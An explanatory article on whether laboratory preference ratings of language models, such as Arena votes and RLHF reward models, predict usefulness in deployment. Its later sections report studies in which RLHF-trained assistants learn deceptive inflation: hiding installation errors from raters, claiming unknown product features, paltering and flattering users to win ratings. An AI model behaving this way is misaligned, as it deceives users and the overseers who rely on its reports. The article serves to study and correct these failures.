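# Whether laboratory preference ratings of language models carry over to real-world use

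## What a preference evaluation measures and what transfer would require

In a preference evaluation, people or language models choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, or rate answers, under set conditions. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they produce text in reply to written prompts. Their developers use preference evaluations to rank models, train them and help decide which version to release. The people who judge the answers are called raters, and they may be paid workers, volunteers or experts.

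Unlike a rater, a user comes to a released product with a purpose of their own, such as repairing a program or understanding a lease. Deployment is the use of a model by real users in such a product. An outcome is what happens because of an answer, such as the program running or the tenant signing a bad lease. Transfer is how far a result from the evaluation also holds in deployment. Whether a model that wins votes also serves its users depends on what a vote records and how developers then use it.

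### From one prompt to a score

Arena, a well-known preference evaluation, is a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt on any topic, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for Model A, for Model B, for a tie, or for "both are bad", which rejects both answers. Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for a choice instead of a grade because it is difficult to hold a large and varied public to one grading rubric, while anyone can compare two texts. They also filter out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker, to keep the vote anonymous.

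Some tests replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a large language model that compares the answers. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the example of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which judges such as GPT-4 approximate human preferences at a much lower cost.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a rater's vote between two answers in terms of the perceived quality of each answer and the rater's threshold for accepting an answer. If both answers fall below the threshold, the rater votes "both are bad". Otherwise, the rater votes for the answer with the higher perceived quality. Perceived quality depends on the answer, the task and how closely the rater scrutinizes the text. This description of voting does not include the outcome of using the answer.

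A single vote settles little, so Arena combines many of them with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise choices into one score per competitor. If model A has score s_A and model B has score s_B, the probability that A wins a vote against B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. The votes are known but the scores are not, so a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, set out this rule in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) when it stopped using the Elo system from chess. Elo ratings change after every game and give recent games more weight, which suits players who improve. Most language models on the site stay fixed and all the votes are available, so the order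 of the votes should not matter.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no threshold above which a model counts as useful. A model can rank first even if raters often judge both its answer and its rival's to be bad. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes on average for pairs of unchanging models between May 2023 and August 2024.

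Arena rescales the fitted numbers so that they look like chess ratings, a step that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call "purely cosmetic". The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a version of Arena's code with a starting value of 1,000, a scale of 400 and base 10. On that scale a lead of d points means a win probability of

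1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Arena's (2026) text ranking of November 22, 2026, based on 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. If the current table keeps the same convention, this 7-point lead means that raters would choose Carbon over Argon about 51% of the time, with ties split evenly. They would choose Carbon about 55% of the time over the fifteenth-place model, which has 1,493 points, and about 78% of the time over Granite 4.1 8B, a small, cheap model with 1,305. Models near the top can therefore have different ranks even when raters prefer them almost equally.

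### From votes to training and release

Developers also use votes of this kind to change a model. They first train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answer raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The usual training method applies the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the numbers for two answers replacing the scores of two competitors. Training pushes the number for the answer raters preferred above the number for the other. Unlike a leaderboard, which gives each model one score, a reward model can score any answer, including those no rater has read.

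The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model's predictions become less reliable on text unlike what the raters judged. Any habit that raters reward can spread to answers on subjects they never saw. Misleading training data therefore affect everyone who uses the model, not just buyers who choose one from a leaderboard.

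Votes also inform release decisions. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer can enter an unreleased model, or several variants, under anonymous labels. The site collects at least 1,000 votes, continuing until the rating stabilizes, and reports the result privately to the developer. It also shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models. After release, as Chen and colleagues point out, providers watch ratings for signs that a new version has become worse, and buyers choose from public leaderboards. Votes are one of several inputs, along with A/B tests, which randomly assign users of a live product to one of two versions.

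A thousand votes give a fairly rough estimate. If all of them compared the same two closely matched models, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points, or about 22 points in score. Establishing a 7-point lead would take nearly 10,000 votes on that pair. More votes reduce this sampling error, but they don't correct for using the wrong prompts or the wrong people, or for votes that reward the wrong quality.

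### Two reasons why a result may not transfer

If a model wins a preference evaluation but then disappoints its users, one possible explanation is distribution shift, a difference between the prompts, people or conditions of the evaluation and those of deployment. For example, the evaluation may have contained mostly small talk, while the users write contracts. Under this explanation, the users would have chosen another model if they had voted on their own prompts.

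The other explanation concerns validity, meaning whether people vote for the answers that lead to better outcomes. Users might have voted exactly as the raters did, on the same prompts, and still have chosen an answer that served them worse, such as one that looked complete but contained a wrong dosage.

Writers on evaluation often use phrases such as "real-world performance" to cover both of these questions, although evidence on one does not settle the other. Showing that test prompts resemble users' prompts is evidence about distribution shift, but it does not show whether people vote for the answer that helps, on those prompts or any others.

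Arena's history includes both suspected and known shifts. In 2023 LMSYS rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1,201 and its June replacement at 1,152, a gap that implies the older version would win about 57% of votes between the two. Raters might have preferred the older version. But the site had retired it in the summer, so the two had faced different rivals, and raters' prompts or voting habits could have changed in between. LMSYS therefore put the March version back online and compared the two directly. It still did well after about 1,000 new votes, which supports the explanation that raters preferred it.

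On May 12, 2026, Arena knowingly changed its prompt mix by also counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). These chats have longer and harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that scores could shift slightly as it added earlier votes of this kind. It also found that raters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to account for this. An answer's position on the screen has no bearing on its quality, so this bias is a small, visible failure of validity.

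The social sciences have long dealt with both problems. External validity is the degree to which a finding extends beyond the study to other people, settings and times. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the meaning that people attach to it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiring system that predicts how long employees stay. Even if the predictions are accurate, an employer can't treat a low forecast as evidence of laziness, because people also leave jobs over working conditions or better offers. Similarly, a preference score may predict future votes very well, but using it as a measure of usefulness requires separate evidence that the preferred models are also more useful.

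Ecological validity concerns more specifically how well the conclusions of a laboratory study apply to the real situation they are meant for. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, take over three dimensions of it from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler. For a preference evaluation they come to the following:

- **Stimuli:** whether the prompts and answers in the test resemble what users meet.
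- **Human response:** whether the question put to raters captures what matters in the use at hand.
- **Context:** whether the raters know the situation in which someone will use the answer, and judge from within it.

If the stimuli in an evaluation differ from those in real-world use, the problem is distribution shift; if the evaluation measures the wrong response, the problem is validity. Context can cause both problems, because a rater who is not in the user's situation may represent the wrong population and may also not know enough to see which answer would work.

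The "socio-technical gap" in the title is the distance between what people need in a particular setting and what a technology does. The term comes from Mark Ackerman, who argued in his work on software for cooperation that the gap never closes entirely, because human activity is more flexible than any formal system. Liao and Xiao illustrate it with a tool that summarizes past emails and chats so that a person can write the next message. The summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand, and help the person act. A rater can easily judge whether the text is fluent, but will find it much harder to judge whether it helps with the next message without knowing when and why the reader will use it. Liao and Xiao therefore find that ordinary human ratings cover more of what people require than automatic tests do, but account poorly for context. This criticism applies most directly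 to raters who receive other people's prompts. Visitors to Arena write their own, and some presumably bring a real problem.

Laboratory tests can still be reasonable. Field studies, in which real users do real work with a system, come closest to deployment, but they take the most resources, and greater realism often means less control over the measurement. Liao and Xiao think an evaluation that takes few resources is acceptable for an early academic study of a new method, but that an organization releasing a model widely would be irresponsible to rely on such evaluations alone.

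### What reweighting can repair

A different mix of prompts can reverse a ranking even when the models stay the same and the raters make no errors. In an invented example, raters compare models A and B, and A wins 60% of the votes on casual prompts and 40% on expert prompts. In the test, 90% of the prompts are casual, so A's overall share is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, and A ranks first. In deployment, only 30% are casual. If users there would vote as the raters did on each kind of prompt, reweighting the test results gives A a share of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, and B ranks first. B leads whenever casual prompts make up less than half of the total.

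Reweighting corrects this. Suppose the test gathered 1,000 votes, 900 on casual prompts and 100 on expert ones. The analyst counts each casual vote as one third of a vote (30% divided by 90%) and each expert vote as seven (70% divided by 10%). A's 540 casual wins then count as 180 and its 40 expert wins as 280, which makes 460 out of 1,000, the correct 46%. The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the 100 expert votes, and the reweighted sample is only as informative as 200 equally weighted votes. The 95% margin of error grows from about 3 to about 7 percentage points, so the analyst could no longer tell with confidence which model is ahead.

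To reweight votes to match real-world use, the analyst must know the mix of prompts in deployment. The test must also contain some prompts of every kind that matters, because weights can't make up for missing votes. Arena already reweights votes, but it does so to correct for how often the site shows each pair of models, as Chiang and colleagues describe. This doesn't change the mix of prompts, which comes from the site's visitors.

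Suppose someone also measures outcomes, defined as the share of tasks that people complete correctly with each model. On casual prompts, the models do equally well. On expert prompts, people complete more tasks correctly with A, but raters prefer B, which writes more confidently.

| | Casual prompts | Expert prompts | Test mix (90% casual) | Deployment mix (30% casual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of votes | 60% | 40% | 58% | 46% |
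| Tasks completed correctly with A | 90% | 80% | 89% | 83% |
| Tasks completed correctly with B | 90% | 65% | 87.5% | 72.5% |

A is the better model for deployment by more than ten percentage points. The uncorrected test ranked A first because it happened to contain few of the prompts that raters misjudged. Reweighting gives the votes on those prompts more influence, which moves B into first place. The calculation is correct and accurately predicts how users would vote, but a developer who released B because of it would leave users with more failed tasks.

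A 40% share on expert prompts could mean that A is worse at expert work or that it is better but less pleasing to read, and the votes alone cannot show which. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that when two explanations imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. Other evidence is needed, such as a check of the answers against known facts or a record of what people achieved with them.

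Researchers and developers disagree about how much these problems matter in practice. Some think the prompts and votes of a large public resemble real use closely enough for the ratings to rank models well. Others object that raters choose before they can know which answer would have helped them, so they vote for what looks helpful as they read. Still others think preference is the wrong thing to measure even under ideal conditions, because what people like in an answer can differ from what they need from it.

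## The case that laboratory preferences are a good enough guide

The company behind Arena makes the most confident case for preference evaluations. In June 2025 the company, then called LMArena, argued that its ranking is "based on how people actually use AI". Visitors bring their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. They are unpaid, so they vote out of interest, and some are specialists that a paid-rater firm could not hire. About 70% of prompts each month are new, which stops developers from preparing a model for a known set of questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that developers could exploit the site's private tests. Arena answered that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model", and that fresh votes soon remove any advantage.

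By January 2026 LMArena was claiming that AI developers trusted it as a "gold-standard for evaluating real-world model performance". It has a commercial interest in this view, since it began selling evaluations to developers and businesses in September 2025 and reported annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026.

A more modest version of the argument allows for many mistaken votes. Suppose model A writes the better answer to a share p of the prompts, and raters recognize the better answer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. A's share of the votes is then

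ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(p − 1/2).

If raters pick the better answer more than half the time, the model that is better on most prompts will also get most of the votes. Suppose model A is better than model B on 60% of prompts and raters are right 75% of the time. A then receives 55% of the votes. The raters' mistakes shrink A's lead but don't reverse it, and the lead will still show with enough votes. This assumes that raters judge both models equally well, and the order can reverse if one model's bad answers are harder to spot.

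### InstructGPT and the held-out raters

OpenAI supplied some of the early evidence. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked the answers. Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The researchers split the prompts by customer, so none of the customers in the test set appeared in the training data.

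On those prompts, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

Raters who had contributed no training data to InstructGPT preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the 40 people who trained it did. The researchers hired this second group to test whether the model had simply learned its trainers' tastes. The new raters came from the same suppliers but had not taken the screening test. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and predicted those of the fifth. The predictions were correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. Two of the original raters agreed with each other 72.6%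 of the time, so a reward model could predict the choice of a rater it had not been trained on almost as well as another rater's choice could.

The preferred answers also appeared to be better in ways a reader can check. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

This is good evidence that preferences carry over from one group of contractors to a similar one, but weaker evidence about what customers prefer. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the raters had not written the prompts and could misread what a customer wanted. At first they also asked raters whether each answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the answer. They also suspect that telling raters to reward admissions of uncertainty taught InstructGPT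 to hedge. For example, when they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

### Crowd votes and fact-checked votes

Arena's raters are untrained members of the public, so Chiang and colleagues compared their votes with more careful judgments. They randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

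The crowd agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the difference to voters overlooking factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because the prompt had no single correct answer.

These percentages look less impressive given how often GPT-4-Turbo won. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the time according to the crowd and 89.4% according to the first expert. Even if the two had voted independently, they would have agreed in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of battles. The last column of the table gives this figure for each pair of judges. It is approximate because it ignores ties.

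| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Actual agreement | Agreement expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

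Much of the agreement therefore comes from everyone preferring GPT-4-Turbo overall. Such agreement is enough to rank GPT-4-Turbo first, but it is weaker evidence that the crowd could tell which individual answers were good, especially in the battles with Llama-2-13B.

The experts also gave GPT-4-Turbo a larger share of wins against both opponents than the crowd did, as the formula above predicts if the crowd makes more mistakes but spreads them evenly. However, these models were far apart in quality. Raters now split almost evenly between leading models, so even a small tendency to overlook one model's errors could change their ranking. Chen and colleagues also found that raters' standards rose over time.

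### Preferences and benchmark scores

If raters voted only for charm, their preferences would be only weakly related to a model's exam score. Researchers can check this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, usually with known answers, that a program can mark automatically.

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared human ratings of four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks. They paid 2,104 people to compare Llama 2 Chat's answers with those of GPT-3.5 in about 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. In most areas, the sizes that did better on benchmarks also received better ratings.

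In three categories (adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety), however, the versions with higher benchmark scores tended to receive worse ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may more easily break the rules in these categories, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. Ratings for language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, and for open question answering were unrelated to most benchmarks. The question-answering result surprised the researchers because some of the benchmarks test that skill.

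Four models are very few for this purpose. These four came from one family and differed mainly in size, so any two abilities that improve with size would appear closely related. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also used about 150 benchmark scores to predict one model's ratings from the other three. The predictions were mostly close, but the researchers warn against reading too much into this.

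*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using the benchmark answers of more than 4,000 models, and found a weaker relationship. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the ranking by ordinary benchmark average had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the target ranking for helpfulness, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

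They then gave each benchmark question its own weight. If x_im is model i's score on question m and w_m is the weight of that question, the model's total is

s_i = Σ w_m x_im.

Training adjusts the weights to give model i a higher total, s_i, than model j whenever the target ranking places i above j. For each such pair, it reduces the penalty log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and applied them to the large ones, and the rank correlation rose to 0.71. With a different reward model as the target, it rose only from 0.04 to 0.33.

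Benchmarks can therefore contain information about preferences that a plain average of their scores hides. But in this experiment reward models, not people, scored the answers and supplied the target rankings, a limitation that Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge. If a reward model gives high scores to confident errors, a benchmark reweighted to match its rankings will favour the same models, and agreement between the two would not be evidence that either measures usefulness.

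### Substance, length and flattery

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* gives more direct evidence of what raters reward. It analyses votes collected up to June 2026. Prolific sells access to raters, so it benefits commercially from the conclusion that ordinary people judge well. People from the UK and the US talk to two anonymous models about a subject they choose, then pick an overall winner and compare the models on four qualities, including task performance and trust. The study had 23,707 participants and recorded 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

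Prolific used a language model to score the conversations for other features, such as how well an answer achieved the person's goal. It then compared "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, with "cheap wins", in which the less effective answer won and was also longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common, though most votes fit neither category. The gap between the two narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific attributes this to models becoming closer in substance, so that style decides more votes.

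The analysis also estimated how much each feature helps an answer win. One feature was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Each odds ratio below is the factor by which the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The first column pools all the votes. The second adjusts for the general strength of the two models, and the last converts the adjusted ratio into the chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

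| Feature | Odds ratio, pooled | Odds ratio, adjusted for model strength | Chance of winning an even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the person's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Longer answers did not win more often, contrary to a common complaint about preference data. Flattery helped, but less than substance did. On a log-odds scale, the pooled estimate of flattery's effect is about 2.5 times the adjusted estimate, compared with about 1.6 times for substance. Someone who relied on the pooled votes would therefore overestimate the value of flattery, both in itself and relative to substance.

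Prolific attributes the inflated effect of sycophancy in the pooled data to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That is hard to reconcile with its figures. Weak models lose more often, so if they are the sycophantic ones, pooling should make sycophancy look less rewarding. Pooling would normally increase the effect only if the stronger models in these contests were more sycophantic.

Prolific removed the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence from its ranking, and the order barely changed. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, so a buyer would lose little by using the uncorrected version.

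Training a reward model on the pooled votes is riskier, because RLHF can then make the language model more flattering. If every developer did this, all the models could become more sycophantic without changing rank, because the scores are only relative. So far, though, Prolific has found newer models no more sycophantic than older ones.

A language model assigned the scores for substance by reading the conversations, so the scores don't show whether anyone later achieved their goal. Models that scored well on substance also did not always rank high in preference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, received top scores for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking.

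### Ranking models and helping one person

It is much easier to say which model people prefer on average than which answer one person will choose. Prolific tried to predict individual choices from everything it could measure about a conversation, but was never right much more than 66% of the time. Prediction was easy when one answer was clearly better. In close cases, the choice seemed to depend on details Prolific hadn't measured, such as whether the advice fitted the person's situation. Prolific has not yet repeated the same comparisons with the same people, so it can't tell how much of the remaining 34% is due to chance.

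Predicting whether an answer will help that person is even harder, particularly in specialist work. The Next Web (2026) reported criticism that active voters' preferences may not match the needs of particular professions. Even when the voters are experts who catch every mistake, an average can hide an important difference.

Suppose doctors compare two models on questions about drug doses. Model A gives a dangerous dose in 2% of its answers and model B in 0.5%, and the models are otherwise equally good. If the doctors notice every error and always vote against it, A still receives about 49.25% of the votes. Distinguishing this from an even split with 95% confidence would take roughly 17,000 votes, although a patient whose doctor relies on A faces four times the risk of a dangerous dose as one whose doctor relies on B.

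## The case that raters choose before they can know what helped them

The doctors in that example could recognize a dangerous dose by reading it, but many other answers can't be judged by reading alone. A tenant can carefully study an answer about a lease and still not know whether the landlord will return the deposit. Raters vote as soon as they have read the answers, when the facts that would show which one helped may be unavailable to them or may not exist yet. If this is why ratings fail to transfer, hiring more careful raters won't solve the problem.

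Until raters learn those facts, they have to judge an answer largely by how it sounds. In an experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people read the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on the finished answer or look the matter up themselves. Wang and Hu (2026) reproduce the results in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* On legal questions, people relied on the system 83% of the time when the opening expressed strong certainty, 50% when the certainty was moderate and 7% when it was weak. The pattern was similar in mathematics, algebra, philosophy and religion. Relying on an answer is different from voting for it, but sounding certain is likely to help a model win the approval of people like these.

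### A shopping assistant that does not know

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a shop's listing for one television leaves out the resolution, and 30% of televisions with such listings have 8K. The shop's AI assistant can admit that it doesn't know, in which case the customer leaves without buying, or claim that the television has 8K, in which case the customer buys it. The customer's benefit is +1 for buying a television that has 8K, −1 for buying one that doesn't, and 0 for buying nothing.

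The customer has found such assistants right nine times out of ten, so they are 90% confident in the claim. At the end of the chat, they expect a benefit of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The true average benefit is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. Using these benefits as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula gives the following results for the two answers.

| | Admits it does not know | Claims the television has 8K |
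|---|---|---|
| Benefit the customer expects when the chat ends | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average benefit after delivery | 0 | −0.4 |
| Share of votes when the chat ends | 31% | 69% |
| Share of votes after delivery | 59% | 41% |

This customer's trust is reasonable given their experience. Customers who vote early favor the claim whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, but it harms them on average whenever fewer than 50% of such televisions have 8K.

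### What RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF does with votes of this kind. The paper's term for the condition is partial observability, meaning that the model has access to the whole situation but the rater sees only part of it. For example, a ChatGPT user can give a thumbs-up to an answer drawn from web pages the user never saw.

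Let s be everything that happened during a task, o the part of it that the rater saw, and G(s) its true value. The rater doesn't know s, so they form a belief B(s′ | o), the probability they assign to each possible course of events s′ after seeing o. The value they see in the task is then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′).

Raters' votes again follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but they are based on G_obs, which is how good the work looks. Standard RLHF treats the votes as if they reflected G, so even with unlimited votes it trains the model to maximize the average of G_obs.

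Lang and colleagues define two errors that a rater can make about a task. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero when the rater errs in the other direction. They then define two ways in which training can go wrong, both relative to a reference model:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the model increases the average overestimation error and looks better to raters as a result.
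- **Overjustification:** the model reduces the average underestimation error, but its work has a lower true value.

Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose one model looks best but is not among the truly best, and another is truly best but does not look best. The first must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. This follows because, for any model, the average of G_obs minus the average of G equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The model that looks best, which RLHF favours, has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best model, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, or its average underestimation lower.

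In the shopping example, the customer overestimates the purchase's value by 1.8 in the 70% of cases where the television lacks 8K, and underestimates it by 0.2 in the rest. Averaged over all cases, the overestimate is 1.26 and the underestimate is 0.06. The difference of 1.2 is the gap between the 0.8 the customer expects and the true value of −0.4. The honest assistant causes neither error, so the claim is a case of deceptive inflation.

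Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. In one version, the assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure prefers the clean log, and RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors (deceptive inflation). In another version, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log. A rater who suspects that the assistant skipped the work will reward the detailed log, even though they would rather not read it (overjustification). Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace the first failure with the second.

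The theorem doesn't show how often this happens or how much harm it does. It also assumes that raters calculate expected values sensibly, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. They note that the distortion would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly. A customer who knew that the shopping assistant always claims 8K would put the chance of 8K at 30% and prefer the honest answer, but a customer can't learn this from one conversation.

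They also tried to correct for partial observability by building the rater's beliefs into the training. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action, the corrected version chose the right one in three, though the researchers thought one of those successes was luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the votes gave no evidence of which the rater would prefer. Outside a simulation, developers would also need to know what each rater believes.

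### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that even raters who know everything about the conversation still have to predict what will happen when the user acts on the advice, and that the advice itself can make this prediction too optimistic. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates what the user decides and what happens next, and the rater sees this before choosing between two conversations. They simulate the outcomes because exposing people to the real results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical.

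Foresight value is the benefit the rater expects after reading the assistant's answer. Hindsight value is the benefit expected under the simulator's estimates of the state of the world. The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the customer overconfident, but this does not affect the simulator's estimates about the television if developers keep the conversation out of its prompt.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Every task offered three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the features, some of which were marked as unspecified, so the user had to ask about them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users, their feedback and the outcomes. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons to train and validate two smaller Llama models, then tested the resulting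 models on 1,200 new scenarios.

Under immediate feedback, the simulated user chose the better of two conversations without learning how the decision turned out. Under partial hindsight, the user first learned whether the chosen option met the requirement. Under oracle hindsight, the user first saw all the relevant information. The researchers measured satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase was unsuitable, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid twice as much as necessary for a suitable option therefore scored 0.5.

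In the shopping task, immediate feedback raised the satisfaction rating of Llama-2-7B to about 4.9 out of 5, while its true utility fell to −0.71. Since an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below zero, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was about 3.8 and true utility was 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the other two tasks, while hindsight improved utility.

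These customers were simulated, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with an assistant based on Llama-3-8B, and half got the version trained on immediate feedback. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers prepared in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

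| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the closest to an ordinary preference evaluation, and the two assistants differ there by only 0.05, which is well within chance for groups of about 100 people. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings also had no significant correlation with how well their purchases turned out.

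The significance tests treat the 200 people as independent even though they shared ten scenarios, so the very small p-values exaggerate how far the result generalizes. But the hindsight version consistently did better across those scenarios. The participants were also shopping to meet requirements that the researchers had assigned, and they had no television to use afterwards.

### What the immediately rated assistants said

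Some of the same researchers then examined how the assistants had misled people. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit" as statements made without regard to whether they are true. The researchers reused the shopping task and varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information either way.

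When the feature was unspecified, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When the assistant had information that the feature was absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Over the same training, the share of answers with the top satisfaction score rose to more than 80%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate which statements the model treated as probable. After training, its claims to customers no longer followed those estimates, which suggests that it had not become confused about the products.

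*Machine Bullshit* uses "paltering" to mean misleading people with true statements, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Before RLHF, paltering was associated with a utility 0.49 lower than that of an otherwise similar answer. After RLHF, the difference was 0.89, larger than for unverified claims. These figures depend on a language model's labels, and people who labelled such answers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. The counts of false claims about features are more reliable, because each product's features were on record.

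In both studies a language model supplied the ratings used for training, so neither shows that human ratings would have affected the assistants as strongly. When InstructGPT worked from a supplied text, training on people's immediate ratings was associated with less made-up information, but the raters could check each answer against that text. Delayed feedback should therefore matter most when raters have no such text, as with the hidden features of a television.

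### Whether simulated hindsight can be trusted

Liang and colleagues expect hindsight to help even when the simulator is inaccurate, because the assistant can't gain anything by influencing it. They tested this by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcomes and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

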